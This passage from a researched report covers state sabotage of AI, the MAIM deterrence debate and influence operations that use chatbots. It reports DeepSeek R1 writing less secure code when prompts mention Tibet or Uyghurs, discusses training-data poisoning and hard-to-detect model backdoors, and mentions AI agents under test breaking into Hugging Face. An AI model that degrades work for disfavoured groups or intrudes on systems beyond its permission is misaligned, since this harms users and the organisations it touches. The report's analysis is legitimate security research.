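A developer can also introduce a fault into its own model, on purpose or by accident, and pass it on to customers abroad. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of R1, the DeepSeek model that anyone can download and run. The company gave R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases about the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model graded the code.

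Without any added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time, not far above the 16 percent that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43 percent, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

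R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. In some of these, its reasoning contained a detailed plan before it refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model's weights, not a filter in the app.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each combination of phrases produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure amounts to 68 pieces of vulnerable code. The company tested 121 combinations and publicised a striking one, so chance may have exaggerated the result. The grading model was also only 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers. Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink the difference, but a grader that itself reacted to the word "Tibet" could have created a false difference.

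CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate certain groups with bad things, and this association could have affected the code it writes. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere.

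The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives this explanation some support. It describes an earlier account of CrowdStrike's research, in which the groups that received worse code included the Islamic State. The Islamic State is widely disliked outside China too, so a general association with something bad explains the pattern better than a secret plan against China's critics. A saboteur would also have little use for a backdoor that adds eight percentage points to a failure rate of 19 percent, and wouldn't want the model to draw attention to itself by refusing. Whatever the motive, the flaws are equally dangerous to a Tibetan organisation that uses the code.

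### China's worries about data and chips

Chinese officials also worry about sabotage. On 5 August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and counter-espionage, warned on WeChat that false and biased material in AI training data could endanger finance, public safety and healthcare. It said that harmful output rose by 11.2 percent when false text made up 0.01 percent of a training set, and by 7.2 percent when it made up 0.001 percent. Even the smaller share is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, although the two results concern different kinds of damage.

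Five days before that warning, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor in a chip is usually a hidden way for someone else to monitor or control it. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers.

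The regulator did not publish technical evidence with its accusation. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it a commercial reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's. But the suspicion wasn't absurd, because Reuters reported that same August that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch buyers who were diverting them to China. Such a tracker shows where the hardware has gone but doesn't corrupt the chip's calculations.

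### Stuxnet and fast16

States have already sabotaged technical work in secret by corrupting computers. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz so that they wore out or broke. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings, which gave the engineers reason to blame their own equipment. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility.

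An older piece of malware is a closer parallel to the sabotage of AI research, because it attacked calculations. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes software from 2005 that searched for certain engineering and physics programs and altered their code in memory so that they produced slightly wrong results. The three programs that best match its targets are used for work such as crash testing, structural design and water modelling. One of them, LS-DYNA, appears in public reports about Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research.

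Repeating a calculation on a second machine might not have exposed the error, because fast16 spread across the local network and could falsify the results on every computer there. It also checked for common security products before spreading and avoided machines that had them.

SentinelLABS, the research team of an American security company, concludes that fast16 was a state's work but does not name the state. Its main clue is a file that leaked from the American National Security Agency in 2017. The file listed software that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the agency knew of fast16 and didn't want its hackers to interfere with it, which would fit an American operation or an ally's. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that fast16 was probably American and that somebody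 used it against Iran. Reversemode (2026), a security researcher's blog, more cautiously calls it plausible that Iran was relying on software like LS-DYNA at the time.

*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats the exposure of fast16 as a display of American power. That reading needn't conflict with the technical findings, since a government can benefit when its rivals learn what it could do 20 years ago.

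It is unclear how much damage fast16 did. SentinelLABS names no victim and could not identify all the programs fast16 targeted. VPNCentral's *Fast16 malware manipulated nuclear weapons simulation data to sabotage test results*, a second-hand report, describes a later finding that the malware made simulated weapons tests look less successful than they were. If so, engineers might have abandoned a design that worked.

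### Has a state poisoned a rival's model?

None of these cases shows that a state has poisoned a rival's model. The Pravda network comes closest, because it is part of Russia's propaganda effort and its articles appear in chatbots' answers. But the citations suggest the chatbots mostly found the articles by searching, and the tests don't show the articles changed any model's weights. DeepSeek's insecure code came from its own model and was probably an accident.

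To make a convincing case, investigators would have to find the planted documents in the training data, show that the model behaves differently without them, and then work out who wrote them. Outsiders can rarely do even the first, because most leading developers don't publish their training data. The second could require training a large model again, which is expensive. A developer that found a backdoor might also prefer to fix it quietly.

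The history of fast16 suggests that the lack of a proven case should give little comfort. Somebody uploaded one of its main components to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, nearly ten years before SentinelLABS published its analysis. Even in 2026, only one of the service's many scanners flagged the file as malicious, and with limited confidence. A backdoor in a language model could be even harder to find, because there is no separate file to scan and defenders don't know the trigger. The attacker, who does, could type it into the finished chatbot to check whether the poisoning had worked.

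## Sabotage as deterrence: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that can sabotage a rival's AI programme may be able to slow that programme just by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned this idea into a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when the paper was published.

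MAIM is partly a prediction that powerful states will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. It is also a recommendation that governments make these threats clear and predictable, so that they prevent a reckless race without starting a war.

### The argument

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had it might invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps build missile defences good enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Other states could not rely on that state's promise to behave well, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. A decisive lead in AI would therefore threaten a rival's survival.

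The argument also requires that rivals can see the danger coming and stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They expect this to take months or years. It would need data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and most laboratories are poorly protected against spies.

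If all of this is true, a state considering racing ahead would expect to lose its project to sabotage, so it would have a strong reason not to try. Ideally, nobody would have to attack anything.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly severe measures, which they call an escalation ladder.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Spying | Find out what the rival is building and where |
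| Covert sabotage | Use hackers or insiders to tamper with training data, weights or chip production |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disable a data centre's cooling or a power plant that supplies it |
| Physical strikes | Destroy data centres, as a last resort |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. They also let the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough, as *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

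In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds other possibilities, such as secretly hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating leading researchers, or detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks the severe options are much less likely than the mild ones.

The proposal includes several measures to stop a dispute from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also develop inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

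One counterintuitive measure is to avoid protecting AI projects too well. If a state suddenly fortified its data centres, its rivals might attack while they still could, believing that it was about to race ahead. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should therefore not want developers to reach Level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels. But an AI project that a capable state can sabotage is usually one that the same state can steal from. Developers would have to accept the risk of theft for the sake of stability, and would find that hard to justify to their shareholders.

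### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. They point out that AI progressed fairly steadily from 2022 to 2025 and that China stayed about six months behind. China could also steal a leading model, and a country with well-protected nuclear weapons might be able to deter an attack even from a state with much better AI.

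Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher carrying nuclear missiles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could suddenly become a large one. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. The leading companies have commercial reasons to make such predictions, but a government that wrongly dismissed them would have no chance to correct the mistake.

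Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI will improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and that its discoveries will still have to be tested and manufactured. If so, there may never be a moment when one state is about to become unbeatable.

MAIM can work only if governments believe in the danger, whether or not it is real. According to Mazarr, they don't seem to yet. American officials assume that they will stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This seriously weakens MAIM as a description of the present, but one frightening breakthrough could quickly change governments' views.

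### Could a rival see it coming?

*AI Frontiers*, a magazine Hendrycks edits, published one of the most detailed criticisms of his proposal. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, which can matter just as much. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model. American officials in two administrations said R1 had surprised them, although they had been watching China's AI industry for years.

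The article adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and that they have many laboratories to watch. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has good reason to make its progress look slower than it is. Spying to check on a rival looks the same as spying to steal from it, so even the monitoring that MAIM requires could worsen relations.

It is also unclear what a state should watch for. MIRI says that deterrence needs a red line, a clear limit that a rival must cross before it can do what the deterrent is meant to prevent. Fully automated AI research is a poor candidate, because models take over researchers' work gradually. A developer could automate half of its research, then two thirds, then nine tenths, without any single step seeming to justify an attack, and by the time the change was obvious, it might be too late to act.

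Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as the rival's power grid, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail.

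Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments can clarify their limits over time by talking, and that a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

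Deterrence can survive some vagueness, as they argue, but the comparison with the power grid supports their case less than they suggest. When a cyberattack blacks out a city, the attack's effects are obvious, even if people disagree about how to respond. An intelligence recursion would happen on a company's own servers, and outsiders might not know that it had begun. States could manage either vague limits or poor visibility alone, but the combination leaves a lot of room for mistakes.

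Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That seems correct. It means critics can't blame MAIM for the temptation to attack, but it doesn't show that MAIM would reduce that temptation.

### An illustrative example

A simple calculation shows why these mistakes matter. The numbers are invented, and real governments don't make decisions with a formula. Suppose that sabotage pays if

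s × q × L > C + a × R

Here s is the chance that the sabotage works, q is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will succeed if not sabotaged, and L is the attacker's loss if the rival succeeds. C is the cost of the operation, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is the damage from retaliation.

Let s = 0.4, L = 100, C = 2, a = 0.5 and R = 30. The right-hand side is 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 17. If the attacker thinks the rival has a 30 percent chance of success, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, so sabotage isn't worthwhile. At 60 percent the left-hand side is 24, which is enough to justify sabotage. The two sides are equal at 42.5 percent.

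So if the true chance is 30 percent and bad intelligence puts it at 60, a state will launch an attack it would not have wanted with better information. In an example from AI Frontiers, American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite mistake would lead a state to do nothing about a real threat.

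If the chance of identification falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 5, and sabotage becomes worthwhile once the attacker thinks the rival has a 12.5 percent chance. So a state that can hide its involvement may attack on weak suspicions. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a state may hold back for fear of sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible. But in this example, deniable sabotage makes unnecessary attacks more likely.

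Heavier retaliation makes sabotage less attractive. If R is 80, the right-hand side is 42, and sabotage isn't worthwhile even if the attacker is certain that the rival will succeed. A state that wanted to race could try to protect itself by threatening severe retaliation for any sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as an alternative to accepting MAIM.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

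Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a famous success, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware might also have to work on several kinds of machine in many places, and the operators could turn off the power as soon as they noticed the attack.

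David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, had also taken part in exercises where players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other. This slowed both projects, but he had not seen it stop either one, even when players used unrestricted hacking or missile strikes. He admits the sample is small, and the outcome of a game depends heavily on its designers' assumptions.

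A state could also spread its computing across many sites or move it underground. Mazarr, who criticised MAIM in 2025 with two colleagues at RAND, says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this would take a lot of time and money, which a state in a close race can't easily spare. They also think powerful states could block the supply chain for advanced chips for months or years. In their view, MAIM only has to delay a dangerous project for some years, until governments can agree on something more reliable.

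Delay may be worth more than MIRI allows. Western estimates in autumn 2026 gave the United States a lead of six to nine months, so sabotage that delayed American developers by nine months could remove the whole lead. But this only works if the United States doesn't do the same to China. In Abecassis's exercises, each side usually sabotaged the other, which slowed both without making either safe.

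Better defences could also make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing but warn that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. States would then have only missile strikes left to threaten, and a government worried about a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

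### Would the threat deter?

Even effective sabotage might not deter a rival. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. In the example above, a 40 percent chance of success was enough to make sabotage worthwhile, but the rival's project would still have a 60 percent chance of surviving. A government that thought it was competing for control of the world might accept those odds.

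MIRI concludes that the threat would have to extend beyond the AI project to punishments such as attacks on other industries. Such threats are usually more dangerous than threats to make the project fail, because the rival has more reason to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. If its rivals made their most severe threats against the riskiest methods, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to defences. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know that warnings would not stop it. This argument is sensible, but it defends something weaker than deterrence, because a state that continues its project behind stronger defences has not been deterred.

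The threatened state might also retaliate. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might guess this and ignore their threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a form of self-defence, because a state that tries to dominate everyone else has arguably already committed an act of war. They concede that few people see it this way yet, but say attitudes will change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but the most dangerous period would be the one before attitudes had changed on both sides, when one government believed it was enforcing an obvious rule and the other believed it had suffered an unprovoked attack.

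### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper on the mathematics of AI races, shows why nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable. Suppose that a surprise nuclear attack costs I and has a chance π of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal, which wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and does damage D. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that attacking pays only if

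V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With the invented values I = 10 and D = 1,000, an attack with an even chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. Each side can therefore make itself safe by keeping enough weapons where the enemy can't destroy them.

The paper argues that AI is different because the winner of the race would dominate the loser in every field, and the loser would have no way to retaliate. If that is right, the threat of retaliation can't restrain a state that is about to win, so its rivals have to act before it wins.

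Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They say they compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence mainly to help readers understand it, and that MAIM relies on attacking a project early, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think it is unfair to reject MAIM for lacking features such as a guaranteed ability to retaliate.

That deals with the complaint that MAIM is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence, but a more basic one remains. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Iran is also a weak precedent, because it had no nuclear weapons to answer an American attack with, while China has hundreds.

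Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add a reason to expect miscalculation. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a state may not know that hackers have already compromised its systems. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it would win. In her essay for the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps agrees that uncertainty about the technology makes miscalculation more likely. But she argues that faster development could make relations more stable by showing sooner what AI can do. This benefit depends on nothing going wrong in the meantime.

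### How likely it is, and what else states could do

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the prediction. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

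Small changes to his estimates make a large difference to the total, which would be 39 percent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. At either figure, MAIM is likely enough to take seriously but not likely enough to rely on.

Researchers at RAND have proposed making sabotage less useful instead. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and spread out and protect their own data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry, and ways to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy is not intended to win the race or slow it down.

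This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice, which is for states to leave their projects vulnerable. In the worked example, protection that cut the chance of successful sabotage to 15 percent would make an attack pointless at any level of suspicion, because 0.15 × 100 is 15. But a state can't protect everything immediately, and its rivals might attack before it finished. Resilience also doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its own AI.

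MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are far easier to observe than the automation of research. Governments would then have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in doing so.

### Attacks on DeepSeek and on data centres in the Gulf

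On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Its app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and many people found the timing suspicious.

XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, said attackers had been flooding DeepSeek's servers with traffic since early January. Chinese state media quoted a QiAnXin expert who said attempts to guess passwords had come from internet addresses in the United States. XLab later reported that two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) had joined the attack.

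An IP address shows where a device is, but the person controlling it can be anywhere. One of the botnets, RapperBot, was also available for anyone to rent, and in August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running it. The Chinese findings are therefore good evidence of an attack but very weak evidence that the American government was behind it.

The attack would also have been an odd way to hold back Chinese AI. Flooding a website with traffic annoys its users but doesn't damage a model or interrupt its training. A state that wanted to slow DeepSeek down would have done better to interfere quietly with its experiments.

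Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 were far more serious. Iran was then at war with the United States and Israel. The centres mainly provided ordinary cloud computing to businesses and public bodies in the region, and Iranian media claimed that such sites supported American military and intelligence work. There is no public evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

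The attacks do support one claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, that drones can damage data centres quite easily. But Iran attacked buildings just across the Gulf during an open war. China would have to attack the American mainland in peacetime, which would be much harder and would probably start a war.

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to prevent it from gaining a decisive lead. MIRI asks why states have restricted exports but not even begun to threaten sabotage. The simplest explanation is that they don't yet believe a decisive lead is close. They may also have carried out sabotage that nobody has discovered, though secret sabotage would do little to warn rivals.

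### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China took a modest step towards the kind of communication that MAIM calls for. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump had said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

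The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The main difference is that the American statement uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese one uses AI. The White House said the next talks would take place by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported.

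Neither statement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

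Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the United States and China could manage. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to share much.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet taken place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

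The channel covers much less than MAIM would need. The published terms don't mention sabotage, inspections or limits on what either country may build. China also wouldn't learn from a hotline for accidents how close an American laboratory was to superintelligence, so the hotline would do little to correct the kind of mistaken estimate that leads to an attack in the worked example.

It could still prevent a different mistake, in which a state takes an accident for sabotage. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could reasonably have suspected American sabotage, and a quick explanation might have calmed things down. But Beijing would have had to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to give the same one.

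## State influence operations that use generative models

Trying to influence a rival's public is much less likely to start a war than sabotaging its data centres, so a government that doesn't dare attempt sabotage can still run influence operations. States ran fake accounts and fake news sites long before ChatGPT came out. They now use generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video on request, for much of the writing, translating and illustrating, but finding an audience is still harder than producing the content.

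### A forecast from 2023

In January 2023 researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that language models would lead more actors to run influence operations, often by hiring outside firms. They also expected campaigns to become bigger and cheaper, with content that was more convincing and harder to detect. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika, an American company that tracks online campaigns, compared these predictions with what had happened by November 2025.

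The easiest effect to predict was that generative models would make influence operations cheaper. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people around the 2016 American election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about two and a half per person, although the staff also ran the fake accounts. By 2026 one person in a rural district of Bangladesh could run a fake news operation with a program called "fake_news_3.py". Anthropic found that each batch of material the program requested from Claude consisted of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, but Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved.

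The Bangladeshi operator is also an example of the new actors, as is LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic says LKM used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. When a government hires such a firm, the operation is hard to trace back to the government. Anthropic suspected that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo but could not confirm who had paid.

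The forecast was right about actors and costs. Its predictions about quality and detection are more disputed. AI had less effect than expected in the first big test, the many elections of 2024. Meta said afterwards that AI's impact had been "modest and limited in scope". Meta had an interest in saying so, but Graphika's researchers saw much the same in the operations they studied.

### Russian websites and African newspapers

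CopyCop, also tracked as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political groups and fact-checkers. Its operators use language models to copy, translate and slant articles from real news outlets, and sometimes publish their instructions to the models by mistake.

*Generative propaganda*, a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, examined how DCWeekly, an early site in this network, changed after it began using generative AI. The site produced more disinformation, and the range of its content shifted. In a survey experiment, people judged articles from before and after the change, and the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

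This evidence is stronger than most because it compares one site's output with and without AI. But the people behind the site may have made other changes at the same time, which could explain part of the increase. The participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, and few people may have seen them on the open web. Even so, a propagandist benefits from having more articles that are just as persuasive, provided he can find readers.

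Recorded Future, an American security company, counted 120 websites that the CopyCop network registered over three days in May 2024, along with more than 1,000 invented authors. By early June, hardly anyone had shared the new AI-generated articles on social media. The network kept growing, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reports at least 200 more sites from 2025.

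Recorded Future attributes part of the network to John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who told Russian officials that they could change "worldwide AI". The Washington Post and the US Treasury have linked him to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for language models that the network runs on its own machines, where AI companies cannot see how they are used. Recorded Future (2024) notes that Dougan has denied that his sites were part of a Russian influence operation.

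Storm-1516's greatest successes seem to have relied little on language models. Shortly before the 2024 American election, a video appeared in which supposed Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting several times in Georgia. American intelligence agencies said that Russian influence actors had made it, and researchers at Clemson University linked it to Storm-1516. The immigrants were apparently played by actors. The video spread from a popular pro-Trump account on X, whose owner told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post it.

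Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little engagement with CopyCop's posts, while the French agency VIGINUM reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility. The difference may be due to Americans with real followers spreading the network's stories, since most of the reactions would then be to their posts and not to the network's.

In summer 2026 the network targeted an AI project, the Firebird data centre in Hrazdan, which the United States and Armenia both back. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fakes. One invented an imminent earthquake risk, another questioned whether the centre was viable, and the third imitated an Iranian military statement calling the centre a legitimate target. Iran had attacked data centres in the Gulf that March, so the threat was not far-fetched. The fakes' reach grew substantially over three weeks.

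Two other Russian operations have struggled more, and Graphika found that neither got much attention from outsiders. Doppelgänger, the network of imitation news sites, has used AI-generated articles and relied on crude advertisements and fake accounts to attract readers. Operation Overload imitates journalists and officials with AI-generated voices. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, it promoted a fake film that impersonated Tom Cruise.

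Other operators get real newspapers to publish their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who had ChatGPT write long articles about African politics. The user said that one article, which argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with Godsin's byline but no credible evidence that he existed. The photograph used for him also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

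The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A Ghanaian site published one article in which somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving the text garbled.

### Chinese networks and "cyber special operations"

Spamouflage is probably the best-known Chinese influence network. Researchers have followed it since 2019, and in 2023 Meta attributed it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". It floods large and small platforms with identical posts from fake or hijacked accounts. The network has used AI to create profile pictures, fictional Americans and, in 2023, news presenters that Graphika traced to a platform run by the British company Synthesia. The presenters' lips were out of sync with the words, and their scripts contained grammatical mistakes.

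Falsos Amigos, an influence operation that Graphika exposed in August 2025, was very likely run from China. Its 11 websites and 16 social media accounts republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN without crediting it, although some of the pictures still had CGTN's logo. The operators used AI tools to summarise and translate the articles and to draw the websites' logos.

Some operators also use AI for office work. In a 2025 NPR story, OpenAI describes a probably Chinese operation called Sneer Review, whose staff used ChatGPT to write both posts and replies so that people seemed to be talking to each other. They also had it write a performance review that explained in detail how they had set up the operation. Their activity on social media closely matched the review, which makes the review more credible.

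In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused a request from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in China, according to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) says the user wanted to spread negative comments about her and attack her position on immigration.

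The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on "cyber special operations", some of which concerned Takaichi. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. One company's refusal may therefore delay them only briefly, since they can switch to another chatbot.

Besides posting, operators used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). A platform may suspend an account without looking closely if enough users report it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, described the operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to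 discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

Officials have reason to exaggerate when they report to their superiors, and OpenAI saw only the documents that one user chose to have edited. But Anthropic found something similar on its own platform, where an operator whose work matched the priorities of Chinese state security planned to have many accounts report journalists from the Uyghur diaspora. This separate evidence makes the practice more believable, but not its claimed scale. Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who said she did not "see any basis for this accusation".

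### Iran's wartime campaigns

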